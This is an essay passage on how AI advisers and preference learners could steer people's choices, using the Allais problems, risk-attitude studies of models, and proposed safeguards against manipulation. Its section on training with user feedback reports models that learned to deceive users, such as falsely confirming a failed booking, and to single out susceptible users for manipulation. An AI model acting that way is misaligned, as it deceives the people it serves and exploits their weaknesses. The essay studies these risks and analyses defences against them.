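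The reflective version did affect people's judgements about two trolley cases, versions of Switch and Push. It reduced the difference between the two judgements among people who saw the version of Switch first. BIT suggests that it made people consider how similar the cases were. But someone who accepts the Doctrine of Double Effect has a reason to judge them differently, so greater consistency is not clearly an improvement. BIT reports the effect only for this order, so an AI adviser's influence may itself depend on which case comes first.

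### Whether people care who is advising them

Humphrey and Kruse attributed their arguments to economists, and an AI system may have similar authority. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people answered questions, read an AI-generated analysis, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. Some said they changed their answers because they saw the AI as a reliable or expert source, while others had seized on a detail that the analysis emphasized. In both cases, people can reach a better answer without following the argument for it.

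*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), by contrast, reports that participants showed little interest in AI help with decision tasks, even after learning that the models had outperformed them.

Neither finding isolates the effect of labelling an adviser as an AI or a person. A clean test would give everyone the same argument and vary only its stated source. Maier and colleagues told people truthfully whether they were talking to an AI model or a person, but the two kinds of adviser also behaved differently. The AI wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with about 65 for the humans. Only 64% of people with a human adviser believed the adviser was human, although the main results were the same among those who did.

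Maier and colleagues review earlier experiments, which had mixed results. In one, advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from a person or from AI. In another, which used economic games, people preferred human advice and behaved more generously after receiving it. It is unknown whether someone would give up an Allais pattern more readily for "an AI system" than for "some economists".

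### Which revision a model might recommend

Someone who wants to repair an SR′ answer may ask the model which choice to change. The sure-thing principle doesn't determine which one, so the advice may depend on the model's own attitude to risk.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested language models on four axioms of expected utility theory, including independence. Models satisfied the axioms more often when they could reason step by step before answering. Reasoning also pushed them toward maximising expected value, which means ranking gambles by their average payout in money. One small model that the researchers examined in detail, Qwen3-4B, switched from a sure payment to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payout exceeded the sure payment.

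On Savage's version of the Allais problems, this attitude has a clear implication:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First problem | S: $500,000 on average | R: $695,000 on average |
| Second problem | S′: $55,000 on average | R′: $250,000 on average |

A model that maximised expected value would choose RR′. It would advise someone who had answered SR′ to give up the certain $500,000, the opposite of Savage's revision. Expected value treats utility as proportional to money, so x, the utility of $500,000, is 0.2, far below the threshold of 10/11. Few people who could really win these sums would be so indifferent to risk.

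This is an extrapolation from small gambles, and models may be more cautious about life-changing amounts. They may also be more cautious when they answer without reasoning. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, made twelve models choose between investments by replying with a single letter. Every model was averse to risk. The researchers described each model's preferences with the formula

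V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is an investment's expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation of the return, and a larger β means a stronger aversion to risk. The estimates of β varied almost fourfold. For two investments within the range they tested, the formula gives:

| | 6% return, standard deviation 15% | 10% return, standard deviation 30% | Better option for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
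| Qwen 3 (8B), β = 0.0031 | 5.19 | 6.90 | The riskier one |
| Ministral 3 (8B), β = 0.0114 | 3.02 | −1.40 | The safer one |

Two people with the same dilemma could therefore get opposite advice because they use different models. Most of the twelve models are small or have since been superseded, so the differences between them matter more than the exact estimates. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) also found that models' answers to an investor questionnaire differed by developer. Llama was fairly conservative, Gemini moderate and GPT moderately aggressive.

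*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared models and people on identical tasks and found that the models' risk attitudes covered only a narrow part of the human range. If AI advisers passed on their own attitudes, even people who differ widely could end up with rather similar revised choices.

The models' preferences were also sensitive to presentation. Buchanan and Foster found that models ranked investments consistently and almost never chose a plainly worse one. But when both options were identical, nine of the twelve models strongly favoured one because of its position in the list. Adding a third option that was worse in every respect also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two, which may be related to the decoy problem in BIT's trial. These effects would matter most when a model rated two options about equally. The order in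 which a user mentioned S and R might then determine which revision the model recommended.

Emotional language can have a larger effect. When Tak and colleagues prompted a model to feel fear, it never gambled. Someone who mentions being anxious about money might get more cautious advice for the same reason, though the researchers tested the models' own choices, not their advice to anxious users.

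Developers can also set a risk attitude deliberately. Buchanan and Foster trained one version of Llama 3.1 to be almost neutral to risk and another to be more averse to it, and both models' choices closely matched their targets. This could be useful if the target came from the user, but it would also let a company that sells risky investments give its AI adviser a risk attitude that favors those investments.

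Some evidence suggests that a model's own choices poorly predict its advice. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations with participants, its average suggestion was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers'. The model had adapted to the people it was talking to. A model has less to adapt to when a person shows an Allais pattern, because the person leans toward caution in one problem and risk in the other.

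### How much AI advisers infer from a single answer

Once a person has revised a choice, the adviser has to decide how much weight to give it. Financial advice is a comparable case because it often starts from one question about risk tolerance. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) varied only that answer in the prompts for 800 households. The share of savings the models recommended putting into stocks changed by an average of 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Among households whose answer actually changed, it shifted by 24 to 35 points. Repeating an identical prompt shifted it by at most 4.2 points.

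Each step on the risk scale changed the models' advice by about 20 to 28 points, while households that differ by one step differ by only about 10 points in the stocks they hold. The paper acknowledges that this comparison is weak, because people often neglect their investments and good advice might move them further. But people's answers to such questions are unreliable, and the models reacted to them more strongly than unreliable answers could justify. *One Size Fits None* (2026) makes the related criticism that models base their recommendations almost entirely on a person's stated willingness to take risks, which is a noisy measure, and neglect their financial capacity to bear losses.

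If a model treated a revised Allais answer the same way, a brief conversation about hypothetical millions could lead to a large change in someone's pension. Nobody in these studies had tried to influence the answers, so the error at least did not systematically favour the adviser.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, studied an AI system that learned from choices people had not revised. Their 267 participants chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, some designed to produce Allais-type patterns, and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One agent saw only the choices and another saw only the instructions. The researchers then tested how well each predicted the same person's answers to 13 new problems:

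| What the agent had to go on | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Instructions the person wrote | 71% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| A description that an AI model wrote from those choices | 73% |

So the choices were still useful to the learner despite the violations. Both agents did worse with people who showed more Allais-type patterns, but the agent given written instructions declined more. For people with no such patterns, the fitted accuracy was about 77% with instructions and 78% with choices. For people with four, it was about 61% with instructions and 68% with choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences have more dimensions and are harder to put into words. If so, their explanation of a violation may be less accurate than their original answers were.

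The AI model's descriptions also used the words "expected" and "value" seven times as often as the human instructions did, and "highest" and "chance" one-fifth as often. An adviser that summarised a person's choices in this way and asked them to confirm the summary would be promoting expected value without appearing to argue for it.

People were also poor judges of whether an agent had understood them. When they had to choose between two agents and one was more accurate, only 56% picked it, which is not significantly better than guessing. A user's approval is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned the right things about them. Models may also differ in how they weigh a person's choices against their instructions. When the two pointed to different answers, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT 49%.

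### Training on what users reward

An AI system can have a formal incentive to influence the people it learns from, and researchers have tested since 2020 whether training makes systems act on it. The first experiments simulated recommender systems, which choose what people see online. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike showed that an ordinary learning algorithm might not act on such an incentive, but that adding an outer loop that selected the most successful learners could produce systems that did. The selected systems did well partly by changing their simulated users. The researchers proposed moving learners between groups of users, so that no learner would benefit from changes it had caused.

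Micah Carroll and colleagues extended this work in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They trained recommenders on simulated users whose tastes responded to what they saw, and found that training for long-term engagement could produce recommenders that manipulated those tastes. They reduced the manipulation by penalising shifts that would not have happened under a recommender the designers considered safe. As with the counterfactual methods for preference learners, the result depends on which baseline the designers consider safe.

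In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied chatbots rather than recommenders, training language models on approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive, for instance by telling a user that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else. Additional safety training sometimes helped but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

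All of these users were simulated, so the experiments show what training can produce if users reward it. Later experiments with real people had mixed results on what users do reward. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The researchers also found no clear trend toward more sycophancy over time across 54 other models. These findings are reassuring about crude flattery, but Maier and colleagues found that people who thought their adviser, human or AI, agreed with them also tended to think it less manipulative. Training on users' ratings could therefore favour an adviser that steered people in a direction they already liked.

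Average results are also less reassuring if a model can target a small minority of users. It might explain the Allais problems fairly to most users and still learn to push the few who give high ratings after being told what to choose. No experiment with real users appears to have tested for this.

### A system that guides reflection and learns from it

Some researchers have deliberately combined the roles of adviser and learner. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, describe Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, a system that helps people work out what they mean by a value such as respect and then judges an AI agent's behaviour by that definition. In the main study, the agent moved around a small grid of orchards, collecting apples and sometimes entering orchards that belonged to others. The process has five steps:

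1. The system groups recordings of the agent's behaviour by similarity and shows the user a typical one from each group. The user comments on whether the agent was respectful, and why.
2. A language model guesses which features the user is relying on, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It also suggests features that the user has not mentioned. The user explains whether each one matters.
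3. If this changes the user's view of respect, they go back to the first step and revise their comments.
4. Once the user's view has settled, the model estimates the probability *p* that each new recording is respectful and the probability *q* that it is disrespectful. It asks the user about the recording with the highest uncertainty, 1 − |*p* − *q*|, and continues until the uncertainty falls below a set limit.
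5. The model uses the whole conversation to classify new behaviour as respectful or not. These verdicts can serve as the reward for training an agent.

The second step corresponds to explaining a conflict to someone with an Allais pattern, the third to that person's revision, and the last two to the preference learner. The main difference is that the system suggests features to consider instead of arguing for a rule.

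To test the system, the researchers had 21 people go through the dialogue, with each loop limited to one pass, and then label 50 recordings themselves. The system's verdicts agreed with these labels 68% of the time, after adjusting for how common each label was, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. In a second study, nine people judged moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars, and the corresponding figures were 65% and 53%.

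This evaluation could not have detected steering, because people gave the labels only after the dialogue. Suppose the system suggests that respect means staying in one's own orchard, and a user who had never thought about orchards adopts the idea. The user's labels will then match the system's verdicts, and the system will appear to have understood the user. If the dialogue moved two labels in 20 toward the system's hypothesis, agreement would rise by 10 percentage points, about the improvement the researchers found, even if the system understood the user's original view no better. The researchers also scored the version without reflection against the same labels, so it had to predict views that the version with reflection may have helped to form.

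Interviews suggest that some influence of this kind occurred. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), a longer account of the same project, reports that the system's hypotheses and suggestions led several participants to re-evaluate or revise their definitions of respect. One participant said the hypotheses and suggestions had not changed his or her mind. The researchers treat the revisions as evidence that reflection helps people discover their values. They may be right, but the interviews are equally consistent with the system having supplied those values.

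The second study gives some reason to think that steering does not fully explain the improvement. Only one of the nine participants revised earlier comments, compared with seven of the 21 in the first study, yet the improvement was at least as large. The dialogue may have helped people express views they already held. With nine people, though, the improvement could have been anywhere from 4 to 27 percentage points. Researchers could have measured the system's influence by also collecting labels before the dialogue and randomly varying which features the system suggested.

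### An agent that only asks questions

One way to limit influence is to have the system ask questions and give no advice. *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 128 people facing a major decision, such as whether to change jobs or have a child. Everyone first wrote down their thoughts alone and then answered questions from one of two agents. Both agents used the same language model, aimed to broaden and deepen the person's thinking, and had instructions not to introduce new viewpoints.

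The simpler agent based its questions on the conversation so far. The other tracked how much the person had written about feelings, outside circumstances and past experience, then asked about whichever they had neglected or invited them to develop a thought they had mentioned only briefly. People who talked to the simpler agent used about half a standard deviation more language about causes and reasoning, and less about emotions. Among those who used the tracking agent, 72% agreed that it had helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44% for the simpler agent.

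Tarvirdians and colleagues also argue that their agent preserved people's individual styles of thinking, while the simpler agent made everyone more analytical. The evidence for this is weaker. They grouped people by how they wrote at the start, and those who used unusually emotional language would probably have used less of it the second time with either agent. Emotional language in this group did fall by a similar amount with both. The overall difference between the agents is more trustworthy, because the researchers assigned people to agents at random.

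Replacing arguments about the sure-thing principle with neutral questions would raise the same difficulty. Questions about causes and reasons might draw attention to the ten chances in eleven, while questions about feelings might draw it to the regret of losing a certain $500,000. Tarvirdians and colleagues did not ask anyone to make a choice, so it is unclear whether the change in language would have affected what people chose.

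## Telling correction from manipulation

Even an agent that only asks questions affects what people think about, so an adviser cannot avoid influencing them. A preference learner therefore needs a way to decide which revisions to accept as corrections. The simplest rule would be to accept any change that makes a person's choices fit the axioms.

### The case for teaching the axioms

Decision theorists who teach the axioms usually see themselves as helping people do what they already want. Even Kahneman and Tversky, who proposed prospect theory in 1979 as a rival account of how people actually choose, wrote that people normally correct their inconsistencies once they notice them. Savage corrected his own. Dietrich and colleagues add that he could argue for the sure-thing principle in good faith even if others rejected it after equally careful thought.

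People who violate the axioms can also end up with a certain loss. In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) considers this practical argument the most persuasive. Suppose someone has the SR′ pattern and also prefers $500,000 for certain to a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million.

1. The person holds S′ and pays $1 to exchange it for R′, which they prefer.
2. Someone draws a ticket and reveals only whether its number is between 1 and 11. If it isn't, both options pay nothing and the person has lost $1.
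3. If it is, S′ now pays $500,000 for certain and R′ offers a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million. The person pays another $1 to change back.

Whichever ticket comes up, the person ends up with less than if they had kept S′. But someone who foresees the second exchange can refuse the first, or resolve to keep R′. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that a person who never exchanges anything is also safe from such losses, even if no consistent ranking fits their choices. The argument also gives no reason to prefer revising to SS′ over revising to RR′, since both prevent the loss.

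### Purified preferences

Many economists go further than teaching. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. They argue that it models a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

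To test the picture, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe without any of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows everything about the pleasure of cake and the health benefits of fruit, and may still find that neither is better overall. If he then takes whatever is at the front, he breaks no principle of sound reasoning that they can identify. Perfect reasoning therefore need not reveal a hidden preference for cake or fruit.

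Purification can give a definite answer to the Allais problems, but the answer depends on the theory behind it. One method estimates people's utilities on the assumption that they give probabilities uneven weights, then replaces those weights with the true probabilities. With the risk function r(p) = p², someone who answers SR′ has an x between 0.33 and 0.83. This whole range is below 10/11, so the purified preference is always RR′, the opposite of Savage's revision. With the weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the range is about 0.68 to 0.95, so the purified preference could be either RR′ or SS′.

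Infante and colleagues also ask what the supposed error is. The method treats people as if they held false beliefs about the probabilities, but the problems state the probabilities. Anyone who has just read that an outcome has a 1% chance will give that figure if asked.

They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as overpaying for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing. For the rest, they suggest a more modest practice they call regularisation. A doctor choosing a treatment might fit a patient's inconsistent answers to expected utility theory because the calculation requires it, without claiming to have found what the patient really wants. A statistician does something similar when assigning a single address to a person with two homes. A preference learner could treat its estimates the same way, but this would protect people only if it changed the system's behaviour,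 for instance by making it ask again before a large decision.

Thoma rejects purification too, but she first offers a more plausible reading of it, in which purified preferences are the ones a person ought to have, given their own desires. This reading doesn't require a hidden agent. Even if expected utility theory is granted for the sake of argument, she thinks purification fails when a person's desires are vague or the person has no settled attitude to risk. Under the theory, such a person should adopt some consistent ranking, but the theory and their desires may not settle which one. She suspects that there is often no psychological fact about whether SS′ or RR′ better reflects the attitudes of someone who answers SR′.

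If she is right, a system that "corrects" SR′ may intervene when the person was not acting against their own interests. It also has to fill the gap, and Thoma suggests that analysts tend to do so with their own values, such as a preference for healthy food or for neutrality toward risk. Asking the person is better, but if they answer arbitrarily, they are making a new decision rather than discovering what they already preferred. Villiger (2026) similarly concludes in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that when two options are neither better than each other nor exactly equal, an AI system can help someone commit to one but cannot establish that it was the better choice.

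### Endorsement after the fact

If the axioms can't identify the right revision, the person may be able to afterward. Someone who misread a probability will be glad that the adviser pointed out the mistake, and people often can't judge an explanation until they have understood it. Kanwal and Tran's proposal for AI systems includes a requirement of this kind, which limits how dissatisfied a person may be with the whole course of events, judged by the preferences they hold at the end.

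Successful manipulation also leaves people satisfied. Carroll and colleagues show this with Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories. If every step is judged by his final preferences, converting him becomes worthwhile after one step instead of three, because his initial horror no longer counts. They compare this objective to the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people judge a response after reading it. A model can win their approval by flattering them or hiding information.

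Endorsement would mean more if people knew what had influenced them. An adviser could tell someone who moved to SS′ that 75% of people finish there after script A but only 25% after script B. Better still, it could show them script B and see whether they change their mind.

### Agreement across procedures

This leads to a stricter standard, which accepts a revision only if the person reaches it under several different conditions. They might hear the arguments in the opposite order, read a good case for the other side, or get the same explanation from someone with no stake in the answer. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a similar rule for measuring welfare. As Thoma describes it, the rule sets aside clear mistakes and then ranks two options only if people choose consistently between them in different contexts.

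The two illustrative scripts show how this could help. Suppose the system presents both scripts to everyone and records a preference only when the two answers agree. Assume for simplicity that a settled person's answer to one script does not affect their answer to the other:

| Population | Procedure | People with a recorded preference | Share of those records that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
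| Half settled on SS′, half on RR′, both scripts mislead | One script | 100% | 65% |
| | Both scripts must agree | 42% | 86% |
| Half settled and honest, half with no settled view | One script | 100% | 50% |
| | Both scripts must agree | 50% | 100% |

Accuracy improves in both populations, and in the second the test removes everyone who had merely accepted the script's conclusion. But the test provides no information about half or more of the users. It could also exclude many real users. Only 71 of Humphrey and Kruse's 147 participants kept to compliance or to SR′ after a single opposing argument, and that was before anyone had varied the order, the wording or the source. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it to appear consistent, which would make the test too easy to pass.

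Errors can also persist. In Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues' study, many people who chose a dominated lottery still chose it after training, so they would pass any test based only on stability. A system could reduce this problem by first checking whether people understand the probabilities and prizes. It would still have to choose which procedures to include in the test. Two almost identical scripts will give the same result for nearly everyone, while a sufficiently varied collection might undermine almost any preference.

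### What the person wanted beforehand

People sometimes say in advance how they want others to influence them. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. If the assistant later persuades her to stop worrying and enjoy fast food, she may be happy, but her earlier request gives her grounds for complaint however she feels now.

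Earlier wishes can also be wrong or out of date. Alice may ask for fast food after thinking it over, and it is not obvious that her earlier wish should take priority. Carroll and colleagues describe a worse case in which a system learns Bob's preferences only after he has become a conspiracy theorist. It would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovered, it would convert him again. Updating the system regularly might not help, because Bob would keep asking for them.

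Wishes about the process carry less of this risk than wishes about the result. For example, a request to hear both sides before changing anything leaves every answer open. It would also help to know whether the person approves of the ticket table as a way of looking at gambles, since Dietrich and colleagues attribute Savage's revision to that approval.

An adviser could therefore ask about the table before using it. But most people have never thought about whether to imagine gambles as numbered tickets. Explaining why it matters would probably take an example, which could influence them before they had said what they wanted.

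### Reflection that depends on its route

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a deeper difficulty in his essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He examines the view that people should value whatever they would value if they were better informed and had reflected more carefully. A person could learn and reflect in many different ways, and the resulting versions of that person might disagree. For example, one might read Savage first and another Allais. To say which version reflected properly, we need a standard for good reflection, and the person's current attitudes may not supply one.

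The two-script example sets this difficulty aside by assuming that each person has a settled view that long reflection would reveal. If the result of reflection depends on the path it takes, no such single view exists, and a learner that accounts for its own influence has nothing definite to estimate. Carlsmith suggests that people may at some point have to choose which kinds of reflection to trust, instead of expecting to discover the answer, but he does not conclude that reflection is useless.

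Nora Ammann, who has written on *The Problem of Legitimate Value Change*, judges a change in values by how it happens rather than by the values that result. People's values change throughout their lives, often for the better, so she does not treat change itself as a harm. On her account, a change is illegitimate when the process undermines the person's ability to keep developing and correcting their own values. Isolating someone from everyone who disagrees would do this, but introducing them to a new kind of music would not.

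This standard does not require knowing where reflection should end, and it explains what is wrong with Bob's conversion even if he is happy afterwards. It is less helpful for a single conversation about the Allais problems, because showing someone the ticket table may determine their answer while leaving them fully able to reconsider tomorrow. The standard is more useful when a person relies on the same adviser for years, especially if they stop hearing arguments from anyone else.

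### Eight objectives for an AI system

Carroll and colleagues turned several of these ideas into objectives that a system could optimise, and compared eight of them:

| Objective | How it evaluates the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the person's preferences at that moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Every step by the preferences the person ends up with | Ignores all earlier objections |
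| Initial reward | Every step by the preferences the person starts with | Can lock those preferences in, or leave the person unhappy later |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the preferences the person would have had without the system | Can't aim for improvement beyond that, and can still lead to unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Often leaves inaction as the only choice |
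| Myopic reward | Only the immediate step, by current preferences | Permits quick forms of influence such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to decide which set that is |
| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often leaves inaction as the only choice |

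The last objective, short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable, is their own proposal. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected reward of policy π as judged by preferences θ. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ the person could come to have.

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other passing policy improves on for some θ without being worse for another.

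Applied to an adviser, this rule would separate correction from manipulation sensibly in some cases. If reward depends on the money people receive, steering someone away from a dominated lottery passes the test, because anybody who prefers more money to less does at least as well. Persuading an RR′ person to adopt SS′ fails the test if the system will then choose safe options that their old preferences rank lower. But the rule counts every preference the person could acquire, including those that only manipulation would produce. If Bob could be turned into a conspiracy theorist, the preferences he would then have could rule out a system that showed him reliable news.

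Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either allow undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They also note that the numbers in Bob's example fit a different story in which the influence seems welcome. The rewards and probabilities alone may therefore not be enough to tell whether a change is a correction. However, they were looking for a single best objective, and they are cautiously optimistic that systems can behave acceptably without one, since people help each other without a theory of whose preferences count.

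### Safeguards in the conversation

Designers can also limit particular ways of steering people. An adviser dealing with the Allais problems could first keep the person's original answers and a record of exactly what it showed them. A revision then adds to the evidence instead of replacing it, and the system can return to the original answers if the revision turns out to be temporary. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, people's unrevised choices predicted their later ones fairly well despite the violations. Keeping both sets of answers means the learner has to handle conflicting evidence and the company has to store more personal data.

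**Giving arguments on both sides** prevents the adviser from choosing who hears what. In Humphrey and Kruse's data, that choice could have moved compliance anywhere between roughly 37% and 81%. People who already satisfy the axiom must hear both arguments too, or the method doesn't work. The adviser can still put more effort into one side, and some argument has to come first. In the disease problem, the order in which people wrote their arguments shifted choices by about 12 percentage points. Choosing the order at random stops the adviser from exploiting this effect, but the order can still influence each person's choice. Presenting two sides would also be misleading when one of them rests on a factual error.

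With **an explicit option to reject the axiom**, people can see that they don't have to be consistent. The adviser should also let them answer "I have no preference", since rejecting a principle differs from being unable to rank two gambles. Some people may pick these options to finish sooner. The system learning from the answers also needs a model that can represent them, because fitting everyone to expected utility theory would discard them.

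**Revising related choices together** makes it harder for an adviser to steer the result by questioning only one of them. In the cycle of jobs, a person who sees all three comparisons can decide which to reverse, but an adviser who asks only about Lisbon and Oslo has already narrowed the choice. However, showing the answers side by side emphasises the conflict and may suggest that something is wrong. Herweg and colleagues used this format but did not test its effect separately.

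**A delay** helps identify revisions that last only as long as the display. The adviser could ask again a few weeks later, using the original wording and no explanation. When Benjamin and colleagues retested students after a gap of this length, most of the cycles the students had removed came back. Delays are inconvenient, though, and fewer than half of those students returned. A lasting change may also not be a genuine correction, since secretly altering people's survey answers has shifted their political attitudes for up to a week.

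Kanwal and Tran propose a further limit: the system must not, on average, increase the factual errors that affect a person's preferences. This rules out lying about the probabilities, and it would also rule out true statements that mislead people about the gambles. The system could still choose between Savage's and Allais's arguments to steer a person toward a particular answer, provided that neither argument gives the person a false belief.

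### Safeguards in the learner

Another approach is to remove the system's incentive to steer people, most directly by separating the adviser, which makes the arguments, from the system that learns. If nothing in the adviser's training depends on which answer people give, training will not favour script A just because SS′ users are easier to satisfy. The company has to maintain this separation too, because a product team that compares scripts by the learner's eventual scores would reconnect the two systems. Even complete separation removes only the incentive, so the learner still needs a record of which script each person saw.

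In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt developed a method for cases where one system does both jobs. Designers first identify a part of the world that the system should not use as a means to its goals, such as people's preferences. The system then gets credit only for effects of its actions that don't pass through that part. In practice, designers score each action as if people's preferences had developed as they would under some default.

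Take the version of the example in which script A converts half of the RR′ people and script B converts half of the SS′ people. With ordinary scoring, A earns 0.85 and B earns 0.75. If the default is a conversation that converts nobody, the path-specific method scores both scripts as though half of the users still preferred SS′:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80.

The system no longer earns a reward for converting people. But if script A earns an extra 0.02 for being slightly quicker, the system will choose it, and 75% of users will still end up with SS′. The method prevents the system from changing preferences in order to score better, but not from changing them as a side effect. It also depends on a good estimate of what people would have wanted under the default, which nobody observes once the system has acted. Carroll and colleagues group the method with their natural shifts objective, which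 has the same weakness.

**Bounded influence**, another of Kanwal and Tran's requirements, limits the side effects themselves. It compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]),

where d is a measure of distance. The gap may not exceed a limit δ at any time, and the sum of the gaps over all time steps may not exceed a budget B.

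The effect of these limits depends heavily on how designers measure preferences. Suppose θ is the person's utility for $500,000, and a conversation raises it from 0.90 to 0.92. This increase of 0.02 crosses the threshold of 10/11 and changes the person's answers from RR′ to SS′. An increase from 0.30 to 0.70 is twenty times as large but changes neither answer.

Lasting changes also use more of the budget than temporary ones. A permanent shift of 0.02 adds 0.02 at every step and uses 1.0 after 50 steps, whereas a distortion of 0.10 that lasts five steps uses only 0.5. A correction that stays with someone could therefore exhaust a budget that several brief manipulations would not. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it limits how far preferences are from the baseline, however quickly they moved there.

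Averages can also hide influence. In Humphrey and Kruse's experiment, 33 people stopped complying with the axiom and 32 began to, so the number of violations rose by one. If designers estimated expected preferences from the whole group, they would find almost no influence, although 65 people had switched. Measuring each person's change before averaging would avoid this, but it requires predicting what that person would have preferred without the system.

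Designers must also choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention for some settings and a human tutor for others. If the baseline is silence, every successful explanation uses up part of the budget. If the baseline is an economist who teaches with Savage's table, the system is allowed to move people as far toward SS′ as that economist would.

### Whether any procedure is neutral

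All of these safeguards require choosing a default, order or display, and critics may object that no choice is neutral. Kanwal and Tran say that systems that structure interaction are never neutral. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made a similar argument for nudges, saying that a cafeteria director has to put the cake somewhere, so she can't avoid influencing what people eat. Critics may then argue that if every explanation influences people, there is no principled difference between correcting them and manipulating them.

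One reply is that rational persuasion respects a person's control over their choices, while other influences exploit flaws in how people decide. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch drew this distinction when criticising nudges. Infante and colleagues object that the distinction seems to assume an inner reasoner who responds to arguments but not to other psychological influences. It is also hard to apply to the Allais problems, because Savage's table is both an argument and a display that makes one comparison more noticeable.

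A better reply to the objection is that even without a neutral script, it matters how someone chooses the script. Tossing a coin between scripts A and B still leaves 35% of settled people reporting the wrong view, but it produces equal numbers of SS′ and RR′ reports, and nobody can use it to increase the share of convenient answers. Script C is better than A or B because 90% of people report their views accurately under it. In practice, a script like C is hard to recognise because nobody can observe people's settled views.

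### Rules on manipulation

Current rules mostly address the more obvious kinds of steering. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect. A separate provision bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

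Choosing between two accurate explanations of the Allais problems would probably not meet this definition, particularly if the gambles were hypothetical. The case would be stronger if a company used a deceptive explanation to push people into unsuitable investments and they lost their savings.

Developers' guidelines set a lower threshold. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells them to influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and not to exploit psychological weaknesses. It adds that something has probably gone wrong if the model would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that a model should not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and they count selective emphasis and the omission of relevant viewpoints as possible forms of steering.

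OpenAI's rule, read literally, would cover an adviser that gave Allais's argument only to people it expected to reach a convenient answer. Enforcing the rule would be harder, because each conversation could look balanced and helpful by itself. To find the pattern, an auditor would have to compare what the system told different users, including those it never told about the conflict.
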